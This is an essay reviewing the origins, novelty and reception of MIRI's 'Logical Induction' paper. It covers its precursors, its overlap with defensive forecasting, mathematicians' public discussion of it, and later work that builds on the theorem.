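In their work on proof-producing reflection, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a way for HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, to reason about the reliability of its own logic. An external reviewer for Open Philanthropy called this "an important milestone" toward the formal analysis of systems that partly understand themselves, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on any self-updating program, the use that motivated it. Benson-Tilsen thought that logical induction supplied one of the insights the project had sought. A system that proves "if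 my future self proves A, then A is true" is inconsistent, but the self-trust theorem provides a workable version that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

Soares and Fallenstein looked for a single decision rule that does well in two kinds of puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has already decided how much money to put in a box, based on a forecast of your choice. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, does badly there. Evidential decision theory, which considers what an action is evidence for, does badly in some medical versions of the problem. Soares and Fallenstein's rule earns more than causal decision theory in the first puzzle and more than evidential decision theory in the second. Bensinger acknowledged that no leading decision theorist had significantly endorsed MIRI's decision theory work in public.

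Philosophers have little reason to be impressed by MIRI's work on decision theory unless they accept MIRI's view of the question. They usually ask which choice is reasonable, and many think causal decision theory gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem even though it earns less. MIRI asks how to program a deterministic robot to do well, and Soares said this approach doesn't fit well into the existing literature.

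*Logical Induction* answers a question that Good and Savage had posed decades earlier for their own reasons. A logician who thinks advanced AI is centuries away can still check the main theorem, compare its consequences with the old list of requirements, and decide how much MIRI achieved. But this can't fully explain the difference in reception between *Logical Induction* and the grain of truth paper, which also answered an existing question with a theorem and had passed peer review. The breadth of the logical induction result, which bears on about ten requirements at once, probably accounts for much of the difference.

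### Earlier probabilities for mathematical statements

How much technical strength the paper shows depends partly on how much of it was new. "Logical Induction" acknowledges that most of its ingredients came from others. Coherence comes from Gaifman, and the basic framework from Abram Demski's 2012 work. Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock had also described a betting market that works as a learning algorithm in 2012.

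Gaifman's definition doesn't provide a way to reach coherent beliefs. Marcus Hutter and three co-authors defined a particular coherent distribution in 2013. It avoids extreme probabilities for claims without proofs, and it satisfies another of Gaifman's requirements, that a reasoner who has seen a property confirmed for each number in turn should become certain in the limit that every number has it.

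The drawback of the distribution of Hutter and his co-authors is that no program can even approximate it, as Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year. They showed that any computable method that avoids extreme beliefs and meets a very weak form of coherence must fail Gaifman's requirement on learning from examples. Logical inductors therefore fail it too. With the consistency of Peano arithmetic, for example, they come to trust each finite instance but never become certain of the general statement. Anyone who thinks that good reasoning must generalize in Gaifman's sense will prefer Hutter's distribution as an ideal and regard logical induction as a compromise needed for computability.

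Demski's method comes closer, because a program can approximate it and it is coherent in the limit. But Soares pointed out that it treats the infinitely many induction axioms of Peano arithmetic as independent, so the probability that all of them hold is zero, like the probability of an endless run of heads. A reasoner can't condition on an event with probability zero, so one using Demski's method can't adopt the axioms of arithmetic and reason from them. A logical inductor gives positive probability in the limit to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list.

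No earlier method both learned frequencies and respected logical relations before the proofs arrived. "Logical Induction" calls it "perhaps remarkable that this can be made to work" and illustrates the point with the algorithm's input. The algorithm receives only reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true", with numbers in place of the basic statements, and from these it develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic.

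### How Garrabrant combined two problems

According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant began in 2013, before he had any contact with MIRI. He wanted to fix probabilities that failed to add up. His idea was to repeatedly find a set of statements whose probabilities should sum to one and shift those probabilities accordingly. In December he described the idea to Demski, whom he knew from a local discussion group. Demski said it was either wrong or equivalent to his own method, and Garrabrant later agreed that Demski's was better.

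After a visit to MIRI in August 2014, Garrabrant set himself a problem about frequencies, which he called the Benford test. Benford's law says that in many collections of numbers about 30% start with the digit 1. An algorithm passes the test if it learns to give this probability to "the first digit is a 1" for numbers too large to calculate. Garrabrant's group failed for six months, and the solution he found in March 2015 was, in his words, "really hacky and ugly". It also wasn't clear that it settled on a fixed probability for any one statement. Demski's method settled but didn't learn frequencies. From then on Garrabrant wanted one algorithm that did both.

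The two precursor papers came out of this effort. *Inductive Coherence* strengthens the requirement of coherence in the limit so that a reasoner must also respect logical relations along the way. Garrabrant defined this property in July 2015 without an algorithm that satisfied it, and a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method did.

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* deals with frequencies when answers may take arbitrarily long to arrive. Standard methods give more weight to forecasters that have been right. Soares explained how these methods can go wrong when a long run of delayed answers all depend on one coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always says heads seems to have been right many times, although it made only one lucky guess. The later proof about digits of pi avoids a similar difficulty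 by using a bettor that waits for one digit to be settled before betting on the next.

Neither precursor paper impressed its reviewers much, and Soares agreed that neither was especially compelling alone. He found the relationship between them interesting, because the simple ways of achieving the two goals appeared incompatible.

Garrabrant had been trying to merge two algorithms. In February 2016, while walking to work, he saw that he could solve the problem by merging the two tests instead. One kind of gambler gets rich by betting against a reasoner who misjudges frequencies, and another by betting against a reasoner whose limiting beliefs are incoherent. Both goals are therefore special cases of requiring that no gambler who sees the probabilities each day, bets whenever he likes and starts with finite wealth can make an infinite profit. Taylor pointed out that the gamblers' bets should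 be continuous, an idea she knew from reflective oracles. The same day, they showed that there is a set of prices that no continuous gambler can beat, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both goals.

By Garrabrant's account, MIRI had the algorithm earlier than its publications suggest. When MIRI presented the precursor papers in April 2016 as solutions to two separate subproblems, it already had an unpublished algorithm that solved both. For much of the next six months, the team wasn't sure whether to make it public, and they spent that time cleaning up the theory. The first algorithm they had found already had basically all the properties in the final paper.

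Garrabrant and Demski were working on the problem before either joined MIRI's staff. MIRI brought them together with Taylor and Fallenstein, who each supplied a necessary step, and paid Garrabrant to continue. This suggests that MIRI is good at finding and supporting talented people, which is a narrower claim than that its research program produces results like this one.

### Defensive forecasting

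The most serious challenge to the paper's novelty concerns the step that Garrabrant and Taylor completed in a day. A reader of a 2021 introduction to logical induction commented that it ought to mention defensive forecasting as a historical precursor. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, treat prediction as a game between a Forecaster, a Skeptic who bets against the forecasts, and Reality, which decides what happens. Each round goes as follows:

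1. Skeptic announces a betting rule S. For every possible forecast p, it gives the number of tickets S(p) that Skeptic will buy at price p. A negative number means selling. The rule must be continuous.
2. Forecaster, who has seen the rule, announces a probability p.
3. Reality announces the outcome y, which is 1 or 0, and each ticket pays y dollars.

Skeptic's capital then changes by this amount:

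S(p) × (y − p)

Vovk and colleagues prove that Forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever Reality does. Forecaster picks a price at which Skeptic makes no bet. If no such price exists, Forecaster sets the price at 1 when Skeptic buys at every price, and at 0 when Skeptic sells at every price. There are no other cases, because Skeptic's bet varies continuously with the price and can't change from buying to selling without reaching zero.

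For a single statement, this is the same argument that the MIRI team use to set a price against one trader. Vovk and colleagues also guard against several betting strategies at once by mixing them into one, much as logical induction mixes all traders into a trading firm. They discuss a sequence, due to the statistician Philip Dawid, in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On this sequence their forecasts tend to 0.5, and no continuous test can detect the error. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion about statements that are true exactly when their price is below 0.5.

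Vovk and colleagues presented this work at a workshop on AI and statistics in January 2005, eleven years before Garrabrant's walk. *Logical Induction* cites nothing by Vovk, Takemura or Shafer, though it warns that it cites only a small sample of the related literature. It credits Beygelzimer and her co-authors for the idea of treating beliefs as market prices.

The objection is right that the paper gives defensive forecasting no credit, but it is less clear whether logical induction descends from defensive forecasting. In his history, Garrabrant traces the continuity step to reflective oracles and doesn't mention defensive forecasting. His work of November 2015 may provide an indirect link. He presented an algorithm whose forecasters could "sleep", giving no probabilities on some days. He also noticed that a version of Solomonoff's predictor built on reflective oracles allows something similar,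 because a forecaster who can see the group's overall probabilities can sit out a day by adopting them. Vovk and Alexey Chernov had already described this method, and at least one reader believes that it influenced logical induction. But Garrabrant doesn't mention them in his account, and independent rediscovery seems more likely.

Each method can do things the other can't. Defensive forecasting is practical. Vovk and colleagues found each forecast by halving the range of possible probabilities ten times. On 1,000 random bits, their forecasts were almost identical to those of a classical rule that tracks the share of 1s so far. When they added 1,000 zeros, the forecasts fell fairly quickly. The method's guarantee also holds in every round, whereas logical induction's guarantees don't cover any particular day. Researchers are still developing the approach. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*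 (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys it and derives simple, near-optimal algorithms from it.

Logical induction handles a harder kind of betting than the game of Vovk and colleagues, in which Reality reveals each outcome before the next round, so everyone knows how much Skeptic has won. A mathematical statement may stay open for a very long time or forever, so the MIRI team had to value a trader's shares in every world that is still possible and use budgets to limit the trader's potential losses. They also had to cover every efficient trader with one program and show that the resulting prices are consistent with logic.

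Pricing many related statements at once is less of an advance than it may seem. Takemura had extended the 2005 argument beyond yes-or-no outcomes in 2004, before the workshop paper appeared. *Predictions as statements and decisions* contains his more general lemma and credits the mathematician Leonid Levin with a related one on tests of randomness. Takemura's lemma, whose proof uses a minimax theorem by Ky Fan, applies to any outcome space that is a compact metric space. The set of all ways to label statements true or false is such a space, so the lemma covers it in principle. But Forecaster must announce a full probability distribution over all those labelings, and Reality must reveal the correct one at the end of the round. A logical inductor, by contrast, posts a finite list of prices, which may contradict one another on any given day, and never learns all the answers.

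An expert on defensive forecasting would therefore have recognized how the algorithm sets its prices but found its treatment of unsettled statements new. If Garrabrant and Taylor did rediscover the price-setting argument in a day, that is evidence of their ability, but it also suggests that nobody at MIRI knew the closest literature well.

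## How mathematicians and computer scientists responded in public

Mathematicians began discussing the paper in public on 19 September 2016, a week after it came out, on the n-Category Café, a group blog about mathematics, physics and philosophy. Qiaochu Yuan, who had ties to MIRI, wrote the post. It drew 25 comments, some from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who co-wrote the paper. Nobody in the discussion seems to have brought up defensive forecasting.

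Yuan introduced the paper by noting that mathematicians already hold opinions about how likely unproved conjectures are, such as the Riemann hypothesis (still open in 2016). For some questions they can even give numbers. If nobody has yet tried to divide a very large number N by anything, a reasonable guess at the chance that it is prime is about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number with 100 digits, this is roughly 1 in 230.

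Yuan's hope that the theory would clarify such reasoning was prompted by an argument about Fermat numbers, which have the form 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five are prime, and nobody has found another prime among them. Kent Boklan and John Conway had recently argued on probabilistic grounds that no more exist. The simplest argument of this kind estimates the chance that a number N is prime as 1/ln N. Each Fermat number has about twice as many digits as the one before, so the estimate halves at every step, and the estimates for all the Fermat numbers after the first five add up to only about 9%. Mathematicians find this sort of argument persuasive, but ordinary probability theory can't explain why, since it gives each of these statements a probability of 0 or 1. Yuan called the hope very speculative, and wanted the work to get more attention from mathematicians.

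The first commenter, Jamie Vicary, complained that Yuan had "stopped just before the fun bit", meaning the explanation of how the algorithm works. Oscar Cunningham explained it the same day in three short paragraphs, calling the traders "bookies" and the trading firm a "super-bookie".

Cunningham's version leaves out the budgets and doesn't account for traders who would buy at any price. But the main idea is right, and Cunningham had it eight days after MIRI released the 130-page paper.

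### Can a logical inductor learn from an analogy?

The longest exchange began with David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics. Corfield liked the premise. He recalled meeting a good deal of scepticism about it in 2003, and he defended it with a remark by the mathematician John Morgan about the Poincaré conjecture. Morgan said experts had not agreed on whether the conjecture was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that implied it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them of both, although that evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's. Morgan called this paradoxical, but Corfield thought one should expect it of people with degrees of belief, because if A implies B, anyone who thinks A is 90% likely must think B is at least as likely.

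Corfield was disappointed by the paper's admission, under desideratum 15, that nobody can direct the algorithm at a chosen question. He took this to mean that the theory would explain very little about what gives a mathematician a reasoned belief in a conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting parts of the subject.

Mike Shulman, a mathematician, thought an algorithm that can't look for evidence about a statement might still weigh the evidence properly when it arrives. He was more interested in whether the limitation was a defect of this one algorithm or applied to all algorithms. If it applied to all of them, there would be no way to tell in advance which mathematical statements bear on each other, which would fit how distant fields keep turning out to overlap.

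Corfield replied that he had in mind the hunches of professionals, and above all analogy. George Pólya, who wrote about plausible reasoning in mathematics, gave the rule that if A is analogous to B and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely. Pólya thought mathematicians sense some common ground that would imply both A and B, often before anyone has a theory of it.

Corfield's example was Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. A polynomial can be written as a product with one factor for each of its roots. Euler treated (sin x)/x, which is not a polynomial, in the same way. Its roots are ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on, which suggests:

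(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²) × (1 − x²/4π²) × (1 − x²/9π²) × ...

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)/π² as the coefficient of x². In the known series for (sin x)/x, that coefficient is −1/6, so 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... must equal π²/6. Euler's answer was correct, but the theorem that justifies the product, due to Karl Weierstrass, belongs to a framework Euler didn't have. Corfield wanted to know what about the resemblance made Euler trust it.

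Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies, adding that he hadn't read how the algorithm worked. Benson-Tilsen answered that in one sense it detects every analogy that an efficient program could. Suppose such a program can generate two lists of hard statements, A_1, A_2, ... about one kind of object and B_1, B_2, ... about another, and A_n and B_n usually have the same truth value. Then the prices the inductor assigns to A_n and B_n on day n converge as n grows, except where a gap between them helps predict when the two statements differ.

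The reason is again that a trader could profit by betting. If the price of A_n stays at 70 cents and the price of B_n at 40 cents, a trader can sell a share in A_n, buy one in B_n and keep the 30-cent difference. When the statements are both true or both false, the two shares cancel out and the trader keeps the 30 cents. It loses money only when A_n is true and B_n is false, and if that happens in fewer than 30% of cases, it makes a profit on average. If it waited for each bet to be settled before making the next, as the seller of 7s did, its winnings would have no limit.

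Shulman found this interesting, "at least philosophically", but doubted that many of the analogies Corfield meant would fit into two lists of statements that correspond one to one. Ronnie Brown, another mathematician in the thread, gave an example that illustrates this doubt. Prime knots resemble prime numbers because joining knots is like multiplying numbers. The analogy is between relations, and no particular knot corresponds to the number 7.

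Benson-Tilsen agreed with Shulman and tried a more general argument. If human mathematicians have a mental procedure for making creative leaps that often turn out to be right, an efficient algorithm could presumably carry it out and bet on the results. A logical inductor would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians, or that algorithm would exploit it.

Both of Benson-Tilsen's arguments need an endless supply of cases, but Euler had only one function and one product. The criterion guarantees nothing about the price of a single statement on a given day, so it can't be used to judge whether Euler was entitled to his confidence, or how far Thurston's work should have raised anyone's confidence in the Poincaré conjecture. The criterion also lets a trader win any finite amount, so someone who wins fifty bets by making fifty brilliant guesses in a lifetime doesn't violate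 it. Even if the procedure behind those guesses could go on producing good ones forever, the theorem would show only that the inductor eventually matches them, not what the procedure is or why its guesses deserve trust.

Yuan wrote that how people actually use analogy is probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. But Corfield had asked about reasoned belief, and whether an analogy is a good reason to believe something is also a question about how one ought to reason. His complaint still stands on that question. Benson-Tilsen showed that the theory can accommodate analogies, which is more than Corfield had expected, but the theory doesn't explain them.

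### The problem of old evidence

Corfield also raised a puzzle from the philosophy of science that the paper is better placed to help with. Suppose a scientist is already certain of some fact e, such as an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, and then discovers that a new theory T accounts for it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of T given e is:

P(T given e) = P(e given T) × P(T) / P(e) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

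The fact makes no difference to the theory's probability. Yet scientists do gain confidence when a theory explains something they already knew.

Corfield's solution used a mathematical example. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, which flattens the shape into a ring, your formula gives the right area for the ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but you have now learned that your formula agrees with it. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but still gave the right area for the ring, then the total chance that it would give the right area was 50% + 10% = 60%, and your confidence should rise to 50/60, or about 83%.

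Shulman said the consensus was that the puzzle came from logical omniscience. A logically omniscient reasoner already knows everything a theory implies. Yuan agreed and pointed to the paper's discussion of the puzzle. A logical inductor can discover new implications, because it gives "T implies e" its own price, and a proof of that statement can change the price of T.

This still doesn't determine how much T's probability should rise. The philosopher Daniel Garber had proposed conditioning on the fact that T implies e. Corfield preferred a looser condition, that T accounts well for e, and thought one also needs a sense of how easily rival theories could do the same. In Corfield's example, the 10% reflects how easily they could, and it comes from the mathematician's judgment.

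Corfield and Shulman tested the theory against problems from their own fields and found it relevant to those problems, but not a full answer to any of them. Neither mentioned AI safety or reported having checked the proofs.

### Terence Tao and John Baez

Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist and the best-known mathematician in the thread, pointed to a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for a "Bayesian" kind of complexity theory, which would also model logical uncertainty. Tao's comment doesn't mention logical induction. Barak's proposal centers on the pseudo-distribution, a set of beliefs that looks like a genuine probability distribution to anyone who can make only limited checks.

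Someone might believe that three coins are each fair and that any two of them land on different sides 75% of the time. No three coins can behave like this, because at most two of the three pairs can differ in any toss. The chances of each pair differing therefore can't add up to more than 200%, and here they add up to 225%.

A limited checker can miss the contradiction. Let x, y and z stand for the three coins, with heads as 1 and tails as −1. The beliefs then imply that xy, yz and xz each average −1/2. The average of a square can't be negative, so a checker can look for a contradiction by calculating the averages of squares. A checker who squares only weighted sums of the three, such as x + y + z, never gets a negative answer. The contradiction shows up when the checker also squares 1 + xy + yz + xz, because the average is then −2.

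Barak's idea clearly resembles logical induction, since both allow a limited reasoner to hold inconsistent beliefs as long as no critic of limited power can exploit them. Logical induction limits the critic's computing time, and pseudo-distributions of this kind limit how complicated the critic's formulas may be. Tao regretted that Barak's idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Garrabrant and colleagues did have one for logical induction, but Tao did not compare the two ideas, so his comment is evidence only of interest in the problem.

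John Baez, a mathematical physicist, replied to Shulman's remark about omniscience that he had nothing to contribute "except a buzzphrase: bounded rationality". Economists use the term for models of people whose thinking takes time and effort. Baez suspected that the idea would matter for a theory of probability in mathematics, and therefore for AI that can do mathematics. He suggested reading the economists' work and thought they might need help from mathematicians. He didn't assess the theorem either.

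Soares took up the suggestion eagerly. He was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, because it provides a model of a large but finite reasoner with reasonable beliefs about mathematics. He listed three areas to work on:

- which results of game theory still hold for players who can't work everything out
- how a reasoner should choose which calculations are worth its time
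- how a program should compare its possible actions, when all but one of them are logically impossible for it

The second is close to the gap that had bothered Corfield, and the third is the problem about impossible outputs that the paper had left open. In the last message in the thread, Soares asked Baez which directions he would like to see people pursue.

### Blog notices and seminars

Other writers noticed the paper that autumn, mostly without judging it. Slate Star Codex's *Links 9/16* (2016), a collection of links on a popular blog, reported on 15 September that MIRI was very excited and that the paper was apparently a big step. Its author added that he was "not really qualified to have an opinion on it". A day earlier, the Bayesian Investor Blog, written by a stock market speculator, had called the paper a "potentially important result" but warned that non-mathematicians would find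 it hard to read. The post overstated the result by saying that it shows how to evade Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A logical inductor can give sensible probabilities to statements that the axioms don't settle, but those statements still can't be proved or disproved from the axioms.

On 21 September the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive for the field, listed the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues. The listing made the paper visible to complexity theorists but is not evidence of what they thought of it.

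Seminars show a little more interest, since someone has to think the subject worth an hour. In November, Critch (2016) spoke at the University of Pennsylvania's Logic and Computation Seminar and presented the algorithm as a candidate model of good reasoning with limited computing resources. Critch is one of the paper's authors, so an abstract for a University of Cambridge session on logical uncertainty is more useful as a reaction. It says that the algorithm has many desirable properties, including computability, but that "unfortunately" it has them only asymptotically, or in the limit. A second Cambridge session covered only the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues.

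### Scott Aaronson

The clearest public praise from a computer scientist outside MIRI came from Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who writes the blog Shtetl-Optimized. On 3 September, before the paper was public, a reader asked in Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized Open Thread* (2016) whether anyone could formalize the idea that some conjectures are more probable than others. Complexity theorists rely on this idea all the time. They value some results mainly as evidence for a conjecture they can't prove, and they call statements "probably" true even though each is simply true or false. The reader suggested defining a probable conjecture as, roughly, one that the mathematical community is more likely to prove than refute, but admitted that this wasn't very rigorous. Another commenter disliked any framework that reduces what we know about a statement to a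 single number.

On 9 October, Aaronson (2016) called MIRI's logical induction paper "major" and "sophisticated" in *Archive for October, 2016*, and wrote that it "takes direct aim" at a question his readers kept raising. He described its method as a market in "mathematical truth futures" and hoped the paper would get the attention it deserved from mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists, AI researchers and economists.

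Aaronson discussed the paper in one paragraph of a long news round-up, and said that the paragraph didn't come close to doing it justice. He didn't say that he had checked the proofs. A few items later, he was more critical of a paper by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark on why deep learning works. Much of it looked to him like standard material in different language, and he doubted that one of its main results, as he would interpret it, could have been proved without a breakthrough in complexity theory. He was evidently willing to voice doubts about a theorem in public, and he voiced none about the logical induction result. MIRI (2016) listed his post and the n-Category Café thread in a single line of its October newsletter as places that had discussed the paper.

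In 2023, Aaronson remarked that research on AI alignment had long lacked both a mathematical theory and data. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2016, when he praised the paper as an answer to a question about betting on mathematics and didn't say whether it would help anyone build a safe AI system. Anyone who cites the praise as support for MIRI's wider program has to account for the later remark, which suggests that he did not think the field had found its theory in 2016.

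## The view that the acclaim was narrow and academic uptake slow

Gregory Lewis thought the praise from bloggers proved little. In October 2016 he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was disappointed to be making much the same complaint he had made in 2012, that MIRI had few tangible accomplishments. He found the interest in logical induction promising, but noted that the people blogging about it were former staff or already in MIRI's circle.

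Lewis also compared logical induction to timeless and updateless decision theory, a family of decision rules that MIRI had developed earlier for puzzles like Newcomb's problem. In his view, MIRI had hyped that work, which then sank into obscurity, and the same might happen to logical induction.

Lewis wanted to see good papers, esteem from others in the field and dealings with industry, as signs of quality that donors could judge. He added that MIRI's ideas would probably also need these to have any effect, since other people would have to take them up. Until then he regarded MIRI's assurances as a "promissory note", and he backed his doubts with a $1,000 bet on Open Philanthropy's next review. He said he would change his mind if the logical induction result caught on, which would probably fix the problem.

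Bensinger replied that the team was submitting the paper to journals. He didn't want MIRI to copy the academic pressure to publish, because he saw freedom from that pressure as an advantage of working at a nonprofit. But he thought *Logical Induction* was useful research and a good way to start collaborations with academics. Soares called Lewis's position reasonable and agreed that a risk-averse donor is right to wait for clearer successes. An academic outside AI and decision theory also replied, saying that respect for MIRI was steadily rising and that praise had come from people who might not have been expected to know of it. This was one person's impression, and the comment didn't name the people who gave the praise.

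### Yuan's ties to MIRI

Lewis had placed Yuan and Aaronson in MIRI's circle, and was right about Yuan. Soares confirmed that Yuan had done an unpaid internship at MIRI in the summer of 2013 and attended three of its early research workshops, and that MIRI had occasionally paid him to tutor its staff. Soares said that, as far as he knew, MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms.

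Whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on who is friends with the authors, and MIRI put the whole argument online, where hostile readers could look for gaps as easily as friends could. That doesn't mean many people checked it, and the best-known commenters hadn't reported doing so.

Yuan's ties to MIRI matter more for the view that the work deserved more attention from mathematicians. In a made-up example, a friend of MIRI has a 90% chance of publicly praising a strong result and a 60% chance of praising a mediocre one, so the friend's praise favors "strong" over "mediocre" by only 1.5 to 1. If a stranger's chances are 10% and 1%, the stranger's praise favors "strong" by 10 to 1. On numbers like these, Aaronson's single paragraph is better evidence of quality than Yuan's long post. But 90% of strangers would say nothing even about a strong result, so their silence in October 2016, a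 month after the paper came out, was weak evidence against it. A month was also too short to check for the papers and collaborations Lewis asked for.

### No journal version

Garrabrant and colleagues kept revising the paper on the preprint server arXiv until 2020, but no journal appears to have published it. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the full paper only as a preprint, and MIRI still called it a preprint on its own web page for the paper in July 2026. Critch lists it as "under review" in *Selected papers* on his website, but that entry is probably years old, since he describes a 2017 paper the same way.

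Journals were open to this kind of work. Critch's list also shows that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* accepted his bounded version of Löb's theorem, written the same year. The length of *Logical Induction* may have been one obstacle, since it would have put off referees.

The shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, did pass peer review. It appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge for computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers. Its title uses terms this audience already used, which probably helped, since MIRI's AI motivation had put off reviewers before.

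Acceptance at TARK shows that specialists without an obvious stake in MIRI found the problem worthwhile and the claims credible, but not that they verified the theorems. The conference paper is 15 pages long, too short to include most of the proofs. Computer scientists often publish a short conference paper and leave the details in a preprint, so the lack of a journal version would seem less odd to them than to a mathematician. On Lewis's first test, MIRI got a respectable refereed paper out of the result, but the full proof never passed review at a mathematics journal.

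### A theory of choice that starts from logical induction

The most substantial follow-up also came out at TARK, six years later. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, ask how an agent should choose between options when it can't work out everything that follows from them. They say logical induction partly inspired their theory and explain why they couldn't simply build on it.

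Oesterheld and colleagues argue that an agent can't simply use a logical inductor to estimate the reward from each option and take the best one, because claims about what would have happened otherwise are difficult to evaluate. The agent takes only one option each time, so if it wrongly expects little from an option, it may never take it and never discover the mistake. Choosing at random now and then would get around the problem, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomize.

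One of their examples shows how badly the standard theory can fail. An agent must choose between option A, which always pays 50 cents, and option B, which pays $1 if the agent's program chooses A on this same problem and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient. If it knows it will take A, it also knows that B is worth $1, so it takes B. If it knows it will take B, it also knows that B is worth nothing, so it takes A. Either way, its choice contradicts what it knew, so no such agent can exist.

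Oesterheld and colleagues drop omniscience and let the agent learn from a long series of decisions. In each round the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. It also listens to a collection of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
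- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the example, one hypothesis always recommends A and promises 50 cents. That promise holds every time, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis forever, and from some point on the agent's estimates must be at least 50 cents. By the first condition, the agent's rewards must then also average at least 50 cents. Option B pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent chooses A in all but a vanishing share of rounds, without ever having to decide what B would have paid.

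An auction between the hypotheses produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 90 cents and delivers 50 loses 40 cents each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid. Small allowances let it try again later. For instance, hypothesis i might get 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, while the total handed out per round shrinks to zero.

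This resembles the way traders with false beliefs use up their budgets in a logical inductor, except that here the winner decides what the agent does. Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they can also learn to defect. Like the theorems in *Logical Induction*, the results hold only in the limit. The agents also lack the logical inductor's coherence, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could provide it.

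The paper is mixed evidence of uptake outside MIRI. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, so this was the sort of academic collaboration Lewis had asked for. But Demski worked at MIRI, and logical induction grew partly out of his earlier framework.

### Other uses of the theorem

The most recent technical work compares logical inductors with a different ideal reasoner. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a version of Solomonoff's predictor that can consult a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device from MIRI's grain of truth paper. One of the questions is whether the predictor's errors cancel out. Write p for the probability it gives on a particular day and x for the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Kusum considers this weighted average over many days:

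sum of w × (x − p), divided by the sum of w

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on p. If w picks out the days when p was between 0.6 and 0.7, an average near zero means that about 60% to 70% of those events happened. Kusum takes the definition of a blurred threshold from *Logical Induction*. The blurring keeps w from jumping at 0.6 or 0.7.

Kusum proves that the average tends to zero on every possible sequence of outcomes, as long as the sum of the weights grows without limit. For logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues had shown in general only that the average keeps returning close to zero, though they proved that it converges to zero under an extra condition on how the answers arrive. Kusum's result applies to an easier situation, in which the predictor sees each outcome before making its next forecast. Kusum's predictor also needs the oracle, whereas an ordinary computer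 can run a logical inductor, however slowly.

The proof uses a familiar argument. If the forecasts were persistently too low, a rival that raised each of them would do better and better. But the predictor already gives some weight to every such rival, which puts a fixed limit on how far any of them can get ahead. Kusum also mentions both defensive forecasting and logical induction as related work on calibration.

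Several other authors describe the theorem without building much on it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and explains its unusual way of valuing shares. A market that paid out only when someone proved a statement would measure the probability that the statement is provable. If neither A nor "not A" has a proof, shares in both would be worthless, and the two probabilities could not add up to 1.

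*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts heuristic estimators with logical inductors. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, so its confidence comes from their track record. A heuristic estimator calculates a value for a mathematical quantity from the informal arguments it is given, for instance by treating two things as independent until someone argues otherwise. Its confidence comes from the argument itself, which is closer to what Corfield had wanted from a theory of mathematical belief.

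The mathematician Lionel Levine wrote the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) to draw colleagues into the field. It discusses programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A program that has found no proof yet may still need an estimate of how likely cooperation is, and Levine suggests that a logical inductor could assign a probability to the statement "the opponent cooperates". Logical induction's guarantees would help only a program that met an endless series of opponents, though, not one that played a single game.

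### Inductive logic without logical induction

Logical induction should interest people who study inductive logic, which assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Carnap worked on it, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked that the language be rich enough for science and the probabilities accessible to a reasoner. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that these two demands conflict. No program can compute probabilities that give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and add up correctly for statements that exclude each other.

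Their proof assumes that such a program exists and goes through all arithmetical statements in order. For each one, it keeps either the statement or its negation, so that the statements kept so far have a positive probability of all being true. At least one choice always works, and the program can eventually find it. This would produce a consistent, computable list that settles every arithmetical question, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

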